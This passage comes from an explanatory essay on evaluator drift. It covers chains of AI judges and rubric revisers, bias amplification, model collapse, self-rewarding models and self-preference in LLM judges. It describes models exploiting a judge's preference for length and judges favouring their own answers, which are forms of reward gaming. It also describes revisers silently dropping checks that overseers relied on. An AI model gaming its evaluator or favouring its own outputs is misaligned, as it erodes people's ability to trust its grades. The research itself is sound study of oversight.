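In the chains of prompts, the model was the same at every step. Developers often train new evaluators, which changes the model itself, so chains of trained models are a closer test of evaluator drift. In most of these experiments, each model is fine-tuned, which means that an existing model is trained further on a fairly small set of examples.

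Researchers build these chains in two ways. In a restarting chain, every generation begins as a copy of the same initial model before it trains on its predecessor's output. In a continuing chain, every generation begins with its predecessor's weights before this training. The convergence theorem assumes that all learners share a prior, so it fits restarting chains much better.

### The prediction that biases grow

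*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to models that train on their own output. In their theory, each generation has three phases. The model first learns from its predecessor's examples. It then works on a task, and the feedback rules out some hypotheses. Finally, it acts as a maximiser, picking the most probable remaining hypothesis and generating examples from it for its successor.

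Ren and colleagues argue that such a chain eventually assigns all probability to one hypothesis, which sits at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that the feedback allows. A slight initial preference would become near-certainty. They call this a double-edged sword. Iteration would make a model much more reliable if it initially gave the right answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one, but it would also discard a good alternative that started out slightly less probable.

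For maximisers, the growth of biases is better treated as a tendency that depends on the data than as a general rule. In the grading example, maximisers that see one label per generation hold the human standard, H, half the time in the long run, even though their prior favours the other standard. Random errors in the labels keep moving the chain between the two standards, so it never settles on either.

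In most of their experiments, Ren and colleagues prompted models without updating their weights. In one, a model saw which objects were present when a light was on or off, guessed what each object did, and wrote new examples for the next generation. The researchers named one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. They tried six versions of the prompt, with hints of different strengths. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, models given five of the six versions became almost certain that the screen's setting was "off".

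The researchers also tested feedback by having a program check every proposed rule against the eight original examples. With this check, the final rules from Claude 3 Haiku correctly predicted an average of 7.5 of the eight examples, up from 6.4 without it. But the examples were compatible with more than one setting for the screen, and 90% of the final rules had it "off" with or without the check. If evaluators behave similarly, repeated checks against a set of human labels will protect the criteria that those labels test, but the models' defaults will determine the rest.

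### Seeded traits that persist or fade

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow when the weights do change. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They used fine-tuning to seed a model with one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. Each model then produced the training data for the next. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how strongly each generation showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a chain as amplifying if, in the fourth cycle or any later one, the score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

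In the first restarting chains, models learned from answers to people's everyday dilemmas. Traits grew only at particular settings. For instance, superstitious optimism increased with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 examples in each later generation, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

Even these cases of growth were hard to reproduce. The researchers repeated several of them ten times with the same settings but new random choices. When they kept the original seeded model, optimism grew in none of the ten new chains and sycophancy grew in five. When they also retrained the seeded model, no chain reproduced the original growth in any of the cases.

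In a second set of restarting chains, the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, and only 12 of 270 chains amplified their trait. Across both sets, more data tended to keep a trait roughly constant, and a mystical, effusive style that the researchers call "bliss" lasted at least 20 cycles. When a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent. For example, one model scored nearly the maximum for optimism while producing little except lucky emojis.

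These results are consistent with Ren and colleagues' prediction because the two papers are about different kinds of bias. Ren and colleagues predict that a chain will strengthen the initial model's existing biases, whereas Roe and colleagues added traits from outside and measured whether those grew. The theory of iterated learning predicts that a trait will fade if the initial model gives it little prior probability.

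### What fading would mean for human criteria

Roe and colleagues find their results encouraging because a harmful trait that fades is no longer a problem. The same results are more worrying for evaluators. Suppose a team fine-tunes a general model on its editors' judgements and uses it to label thousands of new reports. The team then trains a fresh copy of the general model on those labels, and repeats the labelling and training whenever it needs a new evaluator. If the editors' standard behaves like the seeded trait in the experiments, it will either persist or fade towards the general model's defaults.

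The convergence theorem predicts this kind of fading, since the initial model supplies the prior at every generation. It also predicts that more data will slow the process, which is consistent with some traits having stayed constant. A chain of 20 cycles can't show whether those traits would last indefinitely.

These results also fit a simpler explanation, that each model only partly picks up its predecessor's trait. Suppose the initial model scores 10 for a trait, the seeded model scores 70, and each successor picks up only 80% of the difference between its predecessor and the initial model. The next three generations will then score 58, 48 and 41, and the tenth will score about 16. This doesn't require anything like Bayesian inference. Roe and colleagues themselves describe imitation in these chains as "lossy". Their experiments don't separate the two explanations, because in both cases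 the trait moves back towards the initial model and more data could slow it down.

Some human criteria might fade faster than the seeded traits did. An effusive style can appear in almost any answer, so even a small dataset contains many examples of it. But a successor's training data could easily contain no examples of a rule that applies only to rare kinds of report.

### Preference training that builds on old weights

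Traits grew much more reliably when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is the chosen one and the other is rejected. The method compares the model in training with a reference model. If π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference model, training tries to increase

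σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The formula measures how far the model has shifted from the reference towards the chosen answer, so any preference the reference already had for that answer does not count.

In the continuing chains, each cycle started from the previous generation's weights and used that generation as the reference. The chosen answers came from the previous generation and the rejected answers from the initial model. Superstitious optimism and bliss grew over successive cycles under a wide range of settings, and became extreme in some chains. When each cycle restarted from the initial model instead, this growth occurred only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second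 cycle.

An invented example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose 10% of the initial model's answers show a trait, so the odds are 1 to 9, and one cycle of training triples the odds. In a continuing chain, the share of answers with the trait rises to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%. If every cycle restarts from the initial model and has the same effect, the share is 25% after each one.

In these chains, the researchers labelled the newer model's answers as chosen without judging them, to represent users who consistently prefer the latest model. The experiment therefore shows what happens under steady pressure in one direction, but does not measure how often evaluators apply such pressure. Roe and colleagues think sycophancy is a natural candidate for such pressure, because users may keep rewarding agreeable answers. A judge that slightly prefers reports with advice could have a similar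 effect if developers kept training the same weights on its choices.

The growth is also harder to notice than in the other experiments. The models' sentences became much shorter, but GPT-4o-mini still rated most answers as fairly coherent. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of cycles that build on one another.

Restarting stops a bias from building up in an evaluator's weights, but it also discards what the last evaluator learned from people, except for what its labels convey. That drawback doesn't arise with unwanted traits. Continuing from old weights keeps more of the learning, but errors can accumulate. Roe and colleagues didn't test which effect is larger for a standard that developers want to keep. They also used small datasets, models from only two families and 12 test questions per trait, so the balance could be different in a large company's training process.

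### What ten generations of self-training removed

The traits in those experiments came from the researchers. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked instead at what happens to ordinary features of language. "Model collapse" is the loss of quality and variety when models train on their own output. In each generation, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama 2 7B on the previous generation's continuations of 50,000 text passages. They ran the experiment for ten generations and repeated it with Mistral 7B.

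The main measure was how systematically a sentence's structure reflects its meaning. For example, two sentences about one person giving something to another should have similar structures. This was calculated as the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in structure. The correlation was about 0.43 for text written by people. In the Llama chains it began at 0.41, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

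Guo and colleagues expected this rise and fall because of the experiments on invented languages, where structure lasted only if the words also had to be useful. They tested the idea by adding a filter. A larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Only the highest-scoring 70% of passages went to the next generation. Other chains kept a random 70% for comparison.

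| Text passed to the next generation | Systematic structure after ten generations |
|---|---|
| All passages | 0.31 |
| A random 70% | 0.33 |
| The best 70% | 0.48 |

So the effect depended on which passages the filter removed, and shrinking the dataset alone made almost no difference. However, the filter only partly protected irregular English verb forms, which declined by about 43% without it and about 15% with it. A filter of this kind preserves features that raise a passage's score, but other features can continue to change.

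The chains also lost rare features first. Among 50 types of sentence construction, the rarest quarter kept only 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted about nine. One would expect this from a bottleneck, but the default settings used to generate text probably contributed. They made unlikely words even less likely and excluded the least likely ones, so each generation was trained on a slightly narrower range of text than its predecessor could have written.

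The evidence for the early rise is weaker than the evidence for the later fall. The rise might simply have come from the model tidying up messy text. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues started other chains from artificial text that was already highly regular. In those chains the measure rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33, and a rise of 0.02 is weak support for a theory. The findings also come from one paper with five runs per condition. Chains from natural and artificial text ended close together, at 0.31 and 0.33, as expected if the starting text was losing its influence, but the measure was still falling at the end of the natural-text chains.

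### Judges trained on verdicts with known answers

Other researchers have trained successive generations of judges to improve them. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) set out to train a judge without collecting human preferences. They started with human-written instructions and used a model to produce two answers to each. To get the worse answer, they asked the model to write a related but different instruction and answer that well. Such an answer is very likely to be worse for the original instruction, so the researchers knew which answer should win before any judge evaluated the pair.

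In each round, the current judge compared the two answers up to 15 times and explained its reasoning. The researchers kept one explanation that ended in the expected verdict and discarded the pair if there was none. They then trained a fresh copy of the initial model, Llama 3 70B, on these explanations and verdicts. That copy became the judge for the next round.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, used a similar method for judges that evaluate answers about images. For long answers, such as captions, the model introduced errors into one version, for instance by changing the colour or number of objects. For short answers, the model answered each question 16 times, and the researchers treated the most common answer as the better one. They kept a judgement only if the judge chose the expected answer in both orders of presentation. Unlike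 Wang and colleagues, they trained each new judge from the previous judge's weights.

The table shows the results as percentages. The three benchmarks with "RewardBench" in their names test whether a judge picks the better of two answers. The third column shows how often the judge agrees with people's choices on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

| Round | Wang and colleagues, RewardBench | Wang and colleagues, agreement with people | Lin and colleagues, VL-RewardBench | Lin and colleagues, Multimodal RewardBench |
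|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.4 | 77.8 | 38.3 | 49.9 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 78.9 | 48.8 | 53.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 77.5 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 78.9 | – | – |

Wang and colleagues' judge improved on RewardBench in every round, but its agreement with people rose in the first round and then stayed about the same. GPT-4 agreed with people 79.1% of the time, so there may have been little room for improvement. Still, someone who looked only at RewardBench might have thought the judge was getting closer to human criteria in every round.

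Lin and colleagues' judge made large gains on VL-RewardBench, despite a setback in the third round. On the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench, its score rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%. Lin and colleagues point out that their training pairs contained no deliberately harmful or biased answers. The training improved the judge mainly on the kinds of error that the pairs represented.

These chains show that a series of judges doesn't have to get worse, but neither chain is closed, since a judge's verdicts aren't the only guide for its successor. The researchers removed every verdict that conflicted with a label they had set independently of the judge. In the grading example, this would be like deleting every label that contradicts H before the next evaluator sees it, so an evaluator with the wrong standard couldn't pass that standard on directly.

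A judge could still affect its successor indirectly, because it determines which pairs stay in the training data. If a judge reaches the expected verdict on a pair 20% of the time, it has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 15 attempts. If it reaches that verdict only 1% of the time, the chance is 14%, so the researchers usually discard the pair. The next judge therefore gets the least training on the cases that the current judge most consistently gets wrong. This effect weakens if judges improve. The share of data that Lin and colleagues kept rose from 19% to 43% over four rounds.

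The labels also represent only part of what people want. They favor answers that address the right question or describe the picture correctly. To cover a newspaper's policy on anonymous sources, for example, people would have to choose the better answer in each of a new set of pairs.

The labels for short answers depend the most on the model. If the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, the method treats that answer as correct. Even so, in Lin and colleagues' tests on two relevant categories, judges trained this way did better than judges trained with the true answers. The researchers think this is partly because the judge agreed with the majority answer more often, which left more training data. However, the majority answers came from the initial model in every round, so the labels couldn't drift as the judge changed.

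A direct test of evaluator drift would remove these labels. Researchers could train a first judge on human verdicts, have it judge new outputs, and train the next judge on those verdicts alone. They would run many chains, some restarting and some continuing, and compare each generation's verdicts with human verdicts that no judge had seen. The experiments by Wang, Lin and their colleagues already include most of these steps.

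### Models that reward their own answers

Self-rewarding language models come closer to a closed chain. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them as a judge. DPO then trains the model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. The new model writes and scores the answers for the next round, so each judge's scores help shape its successor.

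Developers hope that the model will become a better judge as it becomes better at answering. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing two measures of what a model prefers. One was its verdict when they prompted it to act as a judge. The other came from the DPO formula, in which a model's preferred answers are those whose probability training has increased the most. Over three rounds with Mistral 7B, the two measures disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

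This doesn't show which measure was wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that earlier verdicts may have been inaccurate, or that the model's judging may not have improved because nothing in the procedure trained it directly. Either problem could cause a self-rewarding chain to stall. They trained the two measures to agree and used only the pairs on which the measures agreed. The resulting models won more comparisons on a standard test and were better judges than models trained in the usual way. But two measures inside the same model can agree and still share a mistake. The researchers had to add a length penalty because both measures tended to favour longer answers.

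Self-rewarding chains can also go wrong when the judge's standard hasn't changed. If a fixed judge gives too much credit for length, a model can learn to write longer and longer answers. This exploits a weakness in the judge and differs from evaluator drift, in which the standard changes.

In their only experiment that trained a model's weights, Ren and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 2 7B on its own answers over many rounds, while a separate language model ranked the answers by helpfulness. The answers became much longer than those of a model trained with a more conventional method. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a bias growing through iterated learning. But the judge was the same throughout, so the model may simply have been learning what that judge rewarded. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the answers remained helpful,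 so the judge's preferences must have been at least part of the cause.

Developers can tell exploitation from drift by keeping a fixed set of old outputs and having every new judge grade them. If the verdicts on those outputs change, the standard has changed. If the verdicts stay the same but the judge's scores for new outputs rise while people's ratings of them don't, the model is probably exploiting the judge. In a self-rewarding chain, both can happen together because the model in training is also the judge.

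### Do judges prefer their own answers?

If judges systematically favour their own answers, a self-rewarding chain is consistently pushed away from human criteria. Several earlier papers reported such self-preference, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that they mostly looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than another model's. Those cases often involve questions that are difficult for the judge, so it may choose the wrong answer because of that difficulty, whichever model wrote it.

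To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from a different model. If a judge picks its own bad answers 40% of the time and other models' bad answers 35% of the time, only the five-percentage-point difference counts as self-preference. They applied this correction to four earlier experimental designs, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the original methods had measured. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no bias or was harder on its own answers.

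The bias that remains after the correction varies by model and test. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B was 7.6 percentage points less likely to choose its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. On a test of general helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B was 22.9 points more likely to choose its own inferior answers. On the same test, three small Qwen 2.5 models showed no self-preference, but larger versions favored their own inferior answers by 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. This increase with size comes from one model family on one test, and other language models decided which answers were inferior. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a more capable judge will be more impartial.

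A small self-preference could also grow over a chain. Roe and colleagues cite earlier work in which training language models on their own outputs strengthened the models' preference for their own writing. The correction by Roytburg and colleagues measures single judges, so we can't use it to rule out such growth.

Labelling errors can also cause drift in a chain, even if they don't favour either side, because successors rely more on their prior when labels are less reliable. If the evaluators in the grading example make mistakes on 30% of disputed reports instead of 10%, a successor that sees two labels loses the human standard 63% of the time instead of 19%. As long as successors know the true error rate, the higher rate doesn't change where the chain ends up, but the chain gets most of the way there in one generation.

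## Chains in which models rewrite the evaluation criteria

An evaluator's standard can also drift when nobody trains a model. Teams that grade with checklists often ask a model to review the checklist for gaps and unclear wording, sometimes several times in a row. Asgari and colleagues tested what these reviews do to a checklist when no human labels guide them. Their experiment tests evaluator drift more directly than a chain of rewritten stories does, because it measures how the verdicts change and the researchers know which verdicts are right.

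### Grading security reports

The graded outputs were short reports on the security of cloud computing systems. The researchers invented 12 systems, wrote an inventory of each one's settings, and planted two problems in each. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and the system kept no log of who had opened them. A correct report had to name both problems and make no false claims, but it didn't have to explain how to fix the problems.

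Each system had nine reports, three correct and six flawed. The flawed ones left out a problem, invented one, placed one in the wrong part of the system or exaggerated the consequences of one. For three of the nine, the judge used an inventory with one extra problem, such as access keys that nobody had changed for 400 days. The models that wrote and revised the rubrics never saw this version. In each system, one of these three reports didn't mention the extra problem and should have failed. These 12 reports test whether a judge using the rubric can catch an omission that the rubric's author didn't anticipate.

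The judge was usually Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a report failed if it got a No on any check. The researchers measured the share of correct reports that passed and the share of flawed reports that failed. They avoided overall accuracy because it can make a useless rubric look good. One rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a test set where nine in ten reports are flawed, it would be 89% accurate.

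The chains started from two rubrics. One was hand-written, with six checks per system. It passed 97.2% of correct reports but caught none of the unanticipated omissions. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the other, starting with a draft based only on the inventories. This draft was the rubric with the misleading accuracy, and it failed many correct reports for not recommending repairs. The researchers then showed the model 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail", along with the judge's verdicts. Opus made advice on repairs optional and added an open-ended check for whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory. This label-taught rubric passed 83.3% of correct reports and caught every flawed one.

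### Four rounds of review

In each round, a model received the inventories and the current rubrics. The prompt told it to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another judge might misread and flaws that no check would catch. The model saw no reports, labels or verdicts. Each round was a separate session, so only the rubrics carried over. Most chains allowed any change, but some kept the number of checks fixed or allowed only deletions and merges. The table gives percentages at the start, after two rounds and after four.

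| Starting rubric | Reviser | Correct reports passed | Unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Opus, first run | 97 → 6 → 6 | 0 → 92 → 92 |
| Hand-written | Opus, second run | 97 → 11 → 11 | 0 → 92 → 92 |
| Hand-written | Sonnet | 97 → 81 → 64 | 0 → 17 → 33 |
| Hand-written | Haiku | 97 → 14 → 6 | 0 → 92 → 83 |
| Hand-written | Opus, fixed number of checks | 97 → 75 → 72 | 0 → 25 → 25 |
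| Hand-written | Opus, deletions and merges only | 97 → 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 → 0 |
| Label-taught | Opus, first run | 83 → 83 → 78 | 100 → 17 → 25 |
| Label-taught | Opus, second run | 83 → 83 → 81 | 100 → 17 → 8 |
| Label-taught | Sonnet | 83 → 86 → 67 | 100 → 83 → 25 |
| Label-taught | Haiku | 83 → 83 → 83 | 100 → 83 → 67 |
| Label-taught | Opus, fixed number of checks | 83 → 83 → 81 | 100 → 17 → 17 |
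| Label-taught | Opus, deletions and merges only | 83 → 81 → 83 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

Opus's revisions of the hand-written rubric cut the share of correct reports that passed from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in the other. The main cause was an increase in the number of checks that required advice on repairs, from one at the start to 13 after four rounds. For the system with the exposed payroll files, the final rubric also required the report to mention a missing log elsewhere and at least one minor weakness. All three correct reports on that system failed both of these checks and the one for repair advice.

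The revised rubric also caught 92% of the unanticipated omissions, up from none, but this wasn't a real improvement because the rubric failed nearly every report. In the payroll example, the report with the omission failed the same three checks as the correct reports.

Because a single No fails a report, a fairly small change in a rubric can change many verdicts, and one unwanted requirement per system is enough to produce a collapse like this. When the researchers regraded Opus's original draft and allowed each report one No, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

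The label-taught rubric became too lenient instead. It originally caught all 12 unanticipated omissions, but after Opus's revisions it caught three in one run and one in the other. Opus had deleted the open-ended check for nearly every system, calling it "the vague completeness check" in one of its notes. Sonnet usually kept the check but turned it into a list of expected items, which couldn't catch the omission of anything not on the list. Haiku sometimes wrote into the check that the inventory contained no further weaknesses.

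Like the participant who decided that colour didn't matter to the aliens, the revisers drew a reasonable conclusion from what they could see, since their inventories didn't contain the extra problems. The revised rubrics still caught every planted flaw that the label-taught rubric had caught, so a developer who tested them only on familiar flaws wouldn't have noticed any loss.

Sonnet's revisions of the hand-written rubric did less damage at first, but the pass rate was still falling after four rounds. Keeping the number of checks constant only reduced the damage to that rubric, and it barely protected the open-ended check. Revisions limited to deleting and merging checks did almost no damage. However, the instructions required at least four checks per system, which may have prevented further losses, since the hand-written rubric had shrunk from six checks to four by the end.

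### What the reviews deleted

To find out which checks mattered, Asgari and colleagues divided the responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks it failed. If a report fails two checks, each check gets half. This split follows from the Shapley value, a method in game theory. If the checks are added to an empty rubric in random order, the report starts to fail when the first of those two is added, and each is equally likely to be first.

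Across all 12 chains, the revisers deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught at least one flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had helped to fail a correct one. After Opus's first run on the hand-written rubric, 34 of the 36 correct reports failed. Checks that Opus had added accounted for 19.3 of those failures, and checks it had rewritten accounted for the other 14.7.

The deletions were less harmful than they look in these figures. Revisers often moved a deleted check's requirement into another check, which helps explain why the planted flaws were still caught. The hand-written rubric also had few harmful checks to delete at the start, since it failed only one correct report. Even so, the revisers had no record of what each check had caught, so they couldn't tell a redundant check from an essential one. The same paper also tests rules for accepting or rejecting each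 proposed change.

### Why the model's own tests missed the problem

Having a model test its own rubric may not catch bad revisions. Asgari and colleagues tried this on Opus's original draft. The model wrote 72 test reports and stated which ones should pass, a judge graded them with the rubric, and the model revised the rubric wherever the two disagreed. The judge agreed with the model on 71 or 72 reports in every round, but after three rounds the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports.

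The tests did not expose the problem with the rubric because the model wrote them to the same standard. The reports it expected to pass contained the advice on repairs that the rubric demanded, and none of the tests included a correct report without it. High agreement showed that the rubric expressed the model's standard clearly, but not that anyone else shared that standard. By contrast, a single revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate to more than 80%.

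The researchers set the intended standard in this task, although they told Opus that the labels came from security analysts. A real client might want advice on repairs and prefer Opus's version, but the revisers had no evidence that anyone wanted the change.

### Summaries and answers judged by people

Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels people had made for other purposes. The SummEdits dataset contains conversation summaries that people had marked as consistent or inconsistent with the original conversation. The RAGTruth dataset contains answers and news summaries in which people had marked claims that the source didn't support. For each dataset, Opus wrote a ten-item checklist, revised it once using some of the labels, and then reviewed it for two rounds without labels.

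| Measure, on items not used for teaching | Before labels | After labels | After two rounds of free review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits: consistent summaries passed | 72.5% | 78.4% | 58.8% |
| SummEdits: inconsistent summaries caught | 79.6% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| RAGTruth: faithful responses passed | 42.9% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| RAGTruth: unfaithful responses caught | 91.1% | 89.3% | 94.6% |

On both datasets, most of the damage occurred in the first round. Opus had learned from the labels to tolerate loose paraphrases and small errors in minor details that people had accepted, and the review removed much of this tolerance. On SummEdits, Opus reported that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit". On RAGTruth, it restored a strict rule against even minor misquoted details.

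After the review, each checklist caught a few more bad outputs but also failed many more good ones. On RAGTruth, the share of unfaithful responses caught rose by five percentage points, while the share of faithful responses that passed fell by 23. A team that cared only about catching as many errors as possible might still accept the change.

Deletions and merges alone had little effect on RAGTruth, but they reduced the share of consistent SummEdits summaries that passed to 70.6%. That drop comes from only four summaries, so it could be due to chance, though some merges had also produced longer checks with more ways to fail.

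### Whether the chains approached a prior

If the reviews pulled every rubric towards the reviser's prior, the chains should converge, and their final rubrics should match a separate measure of that prior. Opus's original draft provides such a measure, because Opus wrote it without seeing another rubric or any labels. The draft passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Opus's first chain from the hand-written rubric ended with the same two percentages and the same kind of requirement for advice on repairs.

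The label-taught chains ended with different rubrics from the other chains. They passed 78% and 81% of correct reports in Opus's two runs, and none of their checks required advice on repairs. Opus's chains had changed little since the second round, so a few more rounds probably wouldn't have made them converge. The reviews moved both rubrics towards Opus's idea of a good report, but the experiment didn't show a common end point.

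The difference may depend on what each rubric stated. The hand-written rubric for the payroll example didn't mention repairs, and Opus may have treated this as a gap. The label-taught version stated that recommendations were optional, and no such requirement returned in Opus's chains. Teams could therefore write down what an output may leave out as well as what it must include. This might not be enough, because in the other two datasets Opus removed some exemptions that were just as explicit.

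Those datasets give slightly more support for a common end point. On SummEdits, Asgari and colleagues also had Opus review its original checklist for two rounds. The original checklist had passed 72.5% of consistent summaries and the label-taught one 78.4%, and both ended at 58.8%. On RAGTruth, the gap between the two checklists shrank from 28.5 percentage points to 12.5. But each label-taught checklist was a revision of the original, and two checklists can have the same pass rate while failing different outputs.

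The convergence theorem doesn't cover this process, because the revisers could see the whole rubric. They could have copied it unchanged, but the prompt asked for improvements and warned that incomplete reports should fail, without defining "complete". That probably encouraged them to add to it, just as the text chains drifted more when models had more freedom to change the text.

One could still read the process as Bayesian, since a reviser might treat a rubric as imperfect evidence of what its author wanted and fill in the rest from its own expectations. To test this, researchers could run chains from many different rubrics until the verdicts stop changing, then compare the final rubrics with those the same model writes without a starting rubric.

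They would also need revisers from several developers, because every judge and reviser in this experiment was a Claude model and the demand for advice on repairs may be particular to that family. The samples were small, and only free revision by Opus was run twice on the security task. But a fall from 35 to 2 correct reports out of 36 is far too large to be noise, and some drift occurred with all three revisers.

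### Rubrics that change under a training signal

The revisers in those chains received no feedback on how well their rubrics worked. Other systems revise criteria using some measure of performance. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each one. A smaller model with fixed weights used the rubrics to score the answers. Training alternated between improving the answers and improving the rubrics.

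To train the rubrics, the system needed pairs of answers in which one was better. It could get these without human labels by pairing the model's current answer with one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier, on the assumption that the newer one was better. The reward for a rubric was

0.7 × (score of better answer − score of worse answer) + 0.3 × F

where F is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a vague rubric leads the judge to score two answers 0.7 and 0.6, while a precise one leads it to score them 0.9 and 0.4. If both have the right format, the vague rubric earns 0.37 and the precise one 0.65.

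Training made the criteria more concrete. Criteria that were only labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% of the total to 0.3%, while those with a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model listed five general steps to check, while the trained one put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144. A small judge can check a final answer more reliably than it can follow a proof, but if the model works out the wrong value, the rubric will reward the wrong answer.

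This signal discourages one kind of change that unsupervised review allowed. If no answer contains advice on repairs, a criterion that requires it can't widen the gap between two answers' scores, and it takes weight away from criteria that can. But if newer answers give more advice than older ones, the same signal will reward that criterion, whether or not people want the advice. Consistently preferring a model's newer answers also made traits grow in the experiments on preference training.

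Li and colleagues compared the trained rubrics with expert ones on medical and research questions that were not part of training. GPT-4.1 applied the experts' rubrics to pairs of answers, and the trained rubrics gave the same preference 58.4% of the time on the medical questions and 59.3% on the research ones, compared with 53.0% and 57.2% for the untrained model's rubrics. Guessing would give about 50%, so agreement was still low, but the trained rubrics were closer to the experts' standard than the untrained model's were.

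The system in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the criteria it proposes by having a judge apply them to sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. It removes a criterion if the stronger model's pass rate is more than ten percentage points below the weaker model's, or if another check finds that a poor or evasive answer could satisfy it. A second round of adding and removing criteria brought the rubrics' rankings closer to those from expert rubrics.

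Here too, the signal can fail to detect an unwanted requirement. If neither model's answers include advice on repairs, both pass rates are zero and the criterion passes the comparison. If only the stronger model gives such advice, the criterion looks useful. The method therefore depends on the stronger model being better in the ways people care about.

### Checking agreement with people

In *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model revised the rubrics that a judge used to rate chatbots' conversations with simulated users, while people rated some of the same conversations. People wrote the first versions of six rubrics, for qualities such as keeping to a requested format. After each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for patterns in the judge's explanations of high and low ratings and revised the rubrics to cover them. For instance, after some chatbots dropped a table format the user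 had asked for, Gemini added consistency across turns to the relevant rubric.

Three annotators rated conversations from 40 combinations of user and task in each of three rounds. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average gap between the judge's ratings and the annotators' average fell from 0.70 to 0.55 and then 0.51. A measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more heavily rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The rubrics also grew by more than half, from 1,376 tokens to 2,191. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

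This is good evidence that the rubrics became easier to apply consistently, but much weaker evidence that they stayed close to human criteria, because the annotators used the same revised rubrics as the judge. If a revision had required top marks for any reply with a table, the annotators and the judge would have agreed almost perfectly. The invented languages in Kirby and colleagues' chains similarly became easier to reproduce while losing most of their distinctions. A test for drift would need some annotators to keep using the original rubric or to rate the conversations without one.

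The chatbots' ratings also spread further apart under the revised rubrics. Claude Haiku 4.5's average fell from 4.60 to 4.25 over the three rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4.78 to 4.81. Gemini models served as both judge and reviser, so the rubrics may have moved towards Gemini's own style. But Gemini 2.5 Pro already ranked first under the initial rubrics, and the wider gap could also come from the test conversations, which were changing to probe weaknesses. Human ratings of each chatbot under a fixed standard could help separate these explanations.

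Another option is to leave the criteria alone. In *RecurSE* (2026), a judge improves itself under fixed rubrics written by people, and the process stops if checks against human-verified cases show that the judge is getting worse. Fixed wording doesn't guarantee a fixed standard, however. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use "semantic drift" for a change in what a criterion means in practice while its text stays the same. They propose scoring a fixed set of responses at different times and measuring drift as

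1 − correlation between the current scores and the original ones

They haven't yet tested this measure, and it would miss some of the drift in these experiments. If a judge lowered every score by one point, the correlation would still be 1 and the measured drift would be zero, even though many more outputs might fall below the pass mark. Tracking what share of good outputs the judge passes and what share of bad outputs it catches would reveal the change.

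## What ties a chain of evaluators to human criteria

The convergence theorem assumes that learners get all their data from the previous generation. Most real learners also have some contact with what they are learning about. A cook who inherits a recipe, for instance, can taste the dish. If evaluators see human judgements as well as their predecessor's verdicts, the chain doesn't have to converge to the evaluators' prior. How closely it keeps to human criteria then depends on what each evaluator passes on and how the next one weighs that against the human judgements.

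### Learners who also see the world

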